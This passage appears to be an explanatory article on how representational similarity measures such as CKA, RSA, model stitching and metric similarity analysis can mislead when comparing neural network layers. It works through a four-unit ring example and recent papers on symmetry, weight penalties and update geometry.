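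Many language models also normalise a vector before a layer uses it, which essentially means dividing it by its length. Rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, but stretching one axis changes them by different factors. In the toy example, (3, 0) becomes three times as long and (3, 4) only about twice as long. No single set of weights in the next layer can correct for these differences. This restriction applies to the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Researchers usually take the vectors for their maps from there.

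The queries and keys in the same model can be changed more freely. An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier positions by taking inner products. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any invertible linear map of the queries leaves these inner products unchanged if the keys get a compensating map. The angle between two queries can therefore change without affecting the output. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Changing the queries and keys in this way doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

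Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation should specify which changes count as changes of description only. An invertible linear map can turn a circle into an ellipse, but points that lie in one plane will still lie in one plane. The claim that the months lie in a plane therefore holds for more versions of a layer than the claim that they lie on a circle.

### Four units around a ring

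Normalisation doesn't prevent another kind of change, which *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates with four units. The inputs are directions around a ring, and each unit responds most strongly to its own preferred direction. Its activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and that direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Four such units, spaced 90 degrees apart, are the fewest that can represent the whole ring. With this spacing fixed, the whole set of preferred directions can still be rotated by any angle, called the *offset* φ.

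For inputs that point east, north, west and south, the activation vectors are:

| Input | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| East | (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ) |
| North | (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0) |
| West | (0, sin φ, cos φ, 0) |
| South | (0, 0, sin φ, cos φ) |

All four vectors have length 1, so normalising them would change nothing. Opposite items have an inner product of 0, and neighbouring items have an inner product of sin φ cos φ. The squared distance between neighbours is therefore 2 − 2 sin φ cos φ, and the centred Gram matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 − 2 sin φ cos φ and 0.

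| | φ = 0° | φ = 22.5° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product of neighbours | 0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Distance between neighbours | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Distance between opposite items | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Centred eigenvalues | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.29, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

At 45 degrees the items form a flat square in the right order, and classical MDS reproduces it exactly. At 0 degrees all the distances are equal, so the items form a tetrahedron. The three non-zero eigenvalues are then equal, so every projection of the tetrahedron onto a plane fits equally well. The program might draw a square with north opposite east, or a triangle with the fourth item in the middle. A researcher comparing the two maps might conclude that one network represents a ring and the other represents four unrelated categories.

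Yet the input direction can be recovered exactly from either layer. The next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the coordinates of that unit's preferred direction and adds up the results. When the input is north and the offset is 0, only the north unit is active, which gives (0, 1). At an offset of 45 degrees, the northeast and northwest units are both active at 0.71, and 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71) is again (0, 1). The same calculation works for every direction and every offset.

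As the input goes all the way round, the activation vector traces four quarter circles, which meet at corners where only one unit is active. The difference arises because the offset changes where the four items fall on this curve, though not the curve itself. At 0 degrees the items are at the corners, while at 45 degrees they are in the middle of the quarter circles and the straight line between two neighbours cuts across the corner between them.

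CKA between the tetrahedron and the square is √(2/3), or about 0.82, the lowest for any two offsets. RSA can't compare them with a correlation, because the tetrahedron's distances are all equal. For any two offsets strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1, because each set has only two different distances and neighbours are always closer than opposites. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of items can hide the effect or exaggerate it.

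A symmetry here is a transformation, such as turning the ring, that leaves every set of inputs as common as before. They also show that, in general, shifting a representation by a symmetry keeps all its inner products if and only if a single rotation or reflection takes every old activation vector to the new one. If a layer represents a direction θ as (cos θ, sin θ), turning the ring rotates its vectors, so the distances stay the same. For the four-unit layer, no single rotation takes every old vector to the new one.

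The proof that both versions do the job equally well assumes that the task treats all directions alike. The difference between their maps matters if, for example, the next layer has to separate north and south from east and west. At an offset of 0, a weighted sum can do this. At 45 degrees, the vectors for north and south add up to the same total as those for east and west, so no weighted sum can be high for both north and south and low for both east and west.

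### More units, images and drift

With more units the effect can fade quickly. If each unit responds to half the ring and the number of units *n* is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity of neighbouring items varies with the offset over a range of

(2/*n*) tan(π/*n*)

This is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But the effect persists in larger layers if each unit responds to a narrower range of directions. Training can also reduce the effective number of units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained networks with 15 hidden units to reproduce their inputs, and in some runs the units formed four groups, each sharing a preferred direction. Penalizing activity had a similar result, silencing all but four units.

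After the units had merged, the offset kept drifting as training continued, and the distances between items drifted with it. Researchers have also observed brain activity drifting while task performance holds steady. Earlier explanations of this drift predicted that the distances would stay stable, but in the ring example they change. An auditor comparing two checkpoints of a model might therefore see a map change shape even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

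The effect also appears with pictures. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, then estimated each network's offset from its units' responses. Among the networks with 15 active units, the offset had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity between a network's responses to two pictures 25 degrees apart, but 0.03 with the reconstruction error. Pairs of networks that differed more in offset tended to have lower CKA scores (a correlation of −0.91).

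In three standard vision models, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, CKA between the representations of a rotated picture also changed with the starting angle. This is weaker evidence, because photographs are usually upright and treating some angles differently may be useful for these models. The same applies to months in a language model, since December isn't interchangeable with June in ordinary text. How often exact or nearly exact symmetries affect maps of language models is unknown.

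### The same distances with different functions

Two networks with identical distances at one layer may also do different things, since one of them may not use the arrangement at all. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show mathematically that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, and can also compute different functions with the same representation.

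Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, by which they mean that the best possible readouts could extract the same information about a task from both layers. This only appears to contradict the previous point, because under their definition a network that ignores the information still counts as similar to one that uses it.

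The study tested the claim on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers by *model stitching*, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. It measured the representational similarity of two layers by how much of the variance in each a restricted linear map could predict from the other, taking the lower of the two values. As similarity approached 100%, the stitched networks almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. But stitching often worked well for layers with low similarity too, since two layers can contain the same information about the task and differ in everything else.

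Stitching also has to work in both directions, because a later layer can always be computed from an earlier one in the same network but may lack information that the earlier one contains. The similarity of two layers also depends on the maps allowed between them. It was lowest with rotations alone, higher with rotations and rescaling, and highest with any linear map plus a shift. CKA and RSA closely tracked the similarity measured with rotations and rescaling.

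The guarantee holds only when the similarity is complete. In the example of four sentences that differ in language and truth, a layer that represents only language accounts for 97% of the variance, yet nothing can recover from it whether a sentence is true. The experiments also cover only vision models, and Almudévar and Ortega compared only networks of the same broad type.

Matching activations don't show how a network will learn, either. When training changes the last layer, the change to each output's weights is the activation vector multiplied by the error in that output. If one task produces errors only for "yes" and "no" and another only for "true" and "false", the two tasks change completely different weights, even if all the activations are the same. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) uses a case like this to prove that no measure based only on activations can determine how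 similar two such updates are.

Sweeney then tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions that all ended in "The answer is". Only the words for the two answers varied, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The model's activations before the answer were therefore identical, but training on one pair of words helped much more with some pairs than with others. Choosing the most helpful pair by activation similarity succeeded 20% of the time, the same as guessing. A measure that combined activations with errors succeeded 66.7% of the time, and errors alone succeeded 72.2% of the time.

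This case was deliberately designed to be hard for activations. Across 100 ordinary text domains, activation similarity identified the best source of training data 46.3% of the time, about as often as the combined measure (45.7%) and far more often than chance (4.2%). The proof also applies only to the last layer. So similar activations can be a useful guide to learning, but an auditor can't assume that two models with matching maps will respond the same way to further training.

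### Why training may favour some distances

Many arrangements would work, but training isn't necessarily equally likely to produce each of them. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. It can give the right answers with almost any arrangement of the items in its hidden layer, including one that forms the outline of an elephant. But the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same distances between items, and these distances reflect both the inputs and the hierarchy.

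A penalty on large weights discourages stretching an axis. Suppose a single unit has an incoming weight *a* and an outgoing weight *b*, so that an input of 1 gives an output of *ab*. With *a* = *b* = 1, the squared weights add up to 2. Tripling *a* stretches the unit's axis, and dividing *b* by three keeps the output the same, but the squared weights now add up to 9.11.

Unbalanced weights also make the output more sensitive to random errors in the weights. A small error in *b* changes the output by *a* times that error, and a small error in *a* changes it by *b* times that error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the output is proportional to *a*² + *b*², which is again 2 for the balanced weights and 9.11 for the others. Noise in the input affects both networks equally, because it passes through both weights and their product is the same. This fits a general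 result from Braun and colleagues, who found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts a network's representations, while robustness to noise in the input and good performance on new data do not.

If two networks have similar distances even though their task allows almost any distances, shared pressures of this kind are a plausible explanation. Braun and colleagues suggest that similar representations reflect computational advantages beyond giving the same answers. Their proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results.

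Penalties and noise don't determine the offset in the ring example. Turning all the preferred directions together changes individual weights but not the sum of their squares, so a penalty on that sum doesn't favor any offset. Neither a penalty on activity nor continued training determined the offset. Penalties and noise are therefore a better reply to the objection about stretching than to the one about symmetry.

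The dependence on the offset can be a bug or a feature, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say, and which it is depends on the question. A neuroscientist may want to know whether each neuron responds to one direction alone or together with its neighbours, and the distances distinguish the two cases. The difference is misleading for someone who only wants to know whether two networks can do the same job.

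### Measuring along the curve

In the ring example, geodesic distances solve the problem because they don't depend on the offset. Neighbouring items are always a quarter circle (1.57) apart along the curve, and opposite items are half a circle (3.14) apart. Isomap could approximate these distances, but it would need many more than four items because it also measures each short step in a straight line.

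Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, develop a way to compare networks by such local distances, called *metric similarity analysis* (MSA). It measures how far the activation vector moves when the input changes slightly. If J is the table of these rates of change, a small input step **v** moves the activation vector by a squared distance of **v**ᵀJᵀJ**v**. MSA finds the input directions in which the ratio between two networks' squared distances is largest and smallest. With λ₁ for the largest ratio and λₘ for the smallest, the difference between the networks at that input is

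1 − √(λₘ/λ₁)

Averaging this over the inputs gives a score from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the orientation or overall scale of either network's vectors.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on small networks that sort points on a plane into classes. Networks that start with small weights tend to learn useful features, while those that start with large weights change little during training. Procrustes alignment, which compares overall shape, gave almost perfect similarity between the two kinds. MSA gave a much lower similarity between the two kinds than between networks of the same kind with different random starts. The networks with small starting weights had stretched the plane near the boundaries between classes, and Procrustes alignment largely missed this stretching.

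But stretching an axis can still change the MSA difference, even if the next layer undoes the stretch exactly. Suppose one network's layer copies two input coordinates, and another's triples the first and copies the second. The ratios are 9 and 1, so the MSA difference is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. MSA treats all offsets in the ring example as identical, but only because the input can move in just one direction along a ring. The largest and smallest ratios are then the same, so the difference is zero for any two smooth representations of a ring, however different they are. Some of the alternative formulas that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino discuss would distinguish such representations, but they would also depend on overall scale.

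The method also needs the network itself, not just a table of activations, and a known surface of inputs along which to take small steps. An auditor may have the model but cannot move from "May" to "June" in a prompt by small steps. For a text-to-image model, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino created intermediate inputs by blending the vectors of four prompts, though such blends may not correspond to anything a person could type. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth see a similar obstacle for any measure designed to ignore a symmetry, because building one generally requires knowing how the inputs are arranged. For most concepts in a language model, the researcher hopes to learn that arrangement from the map.
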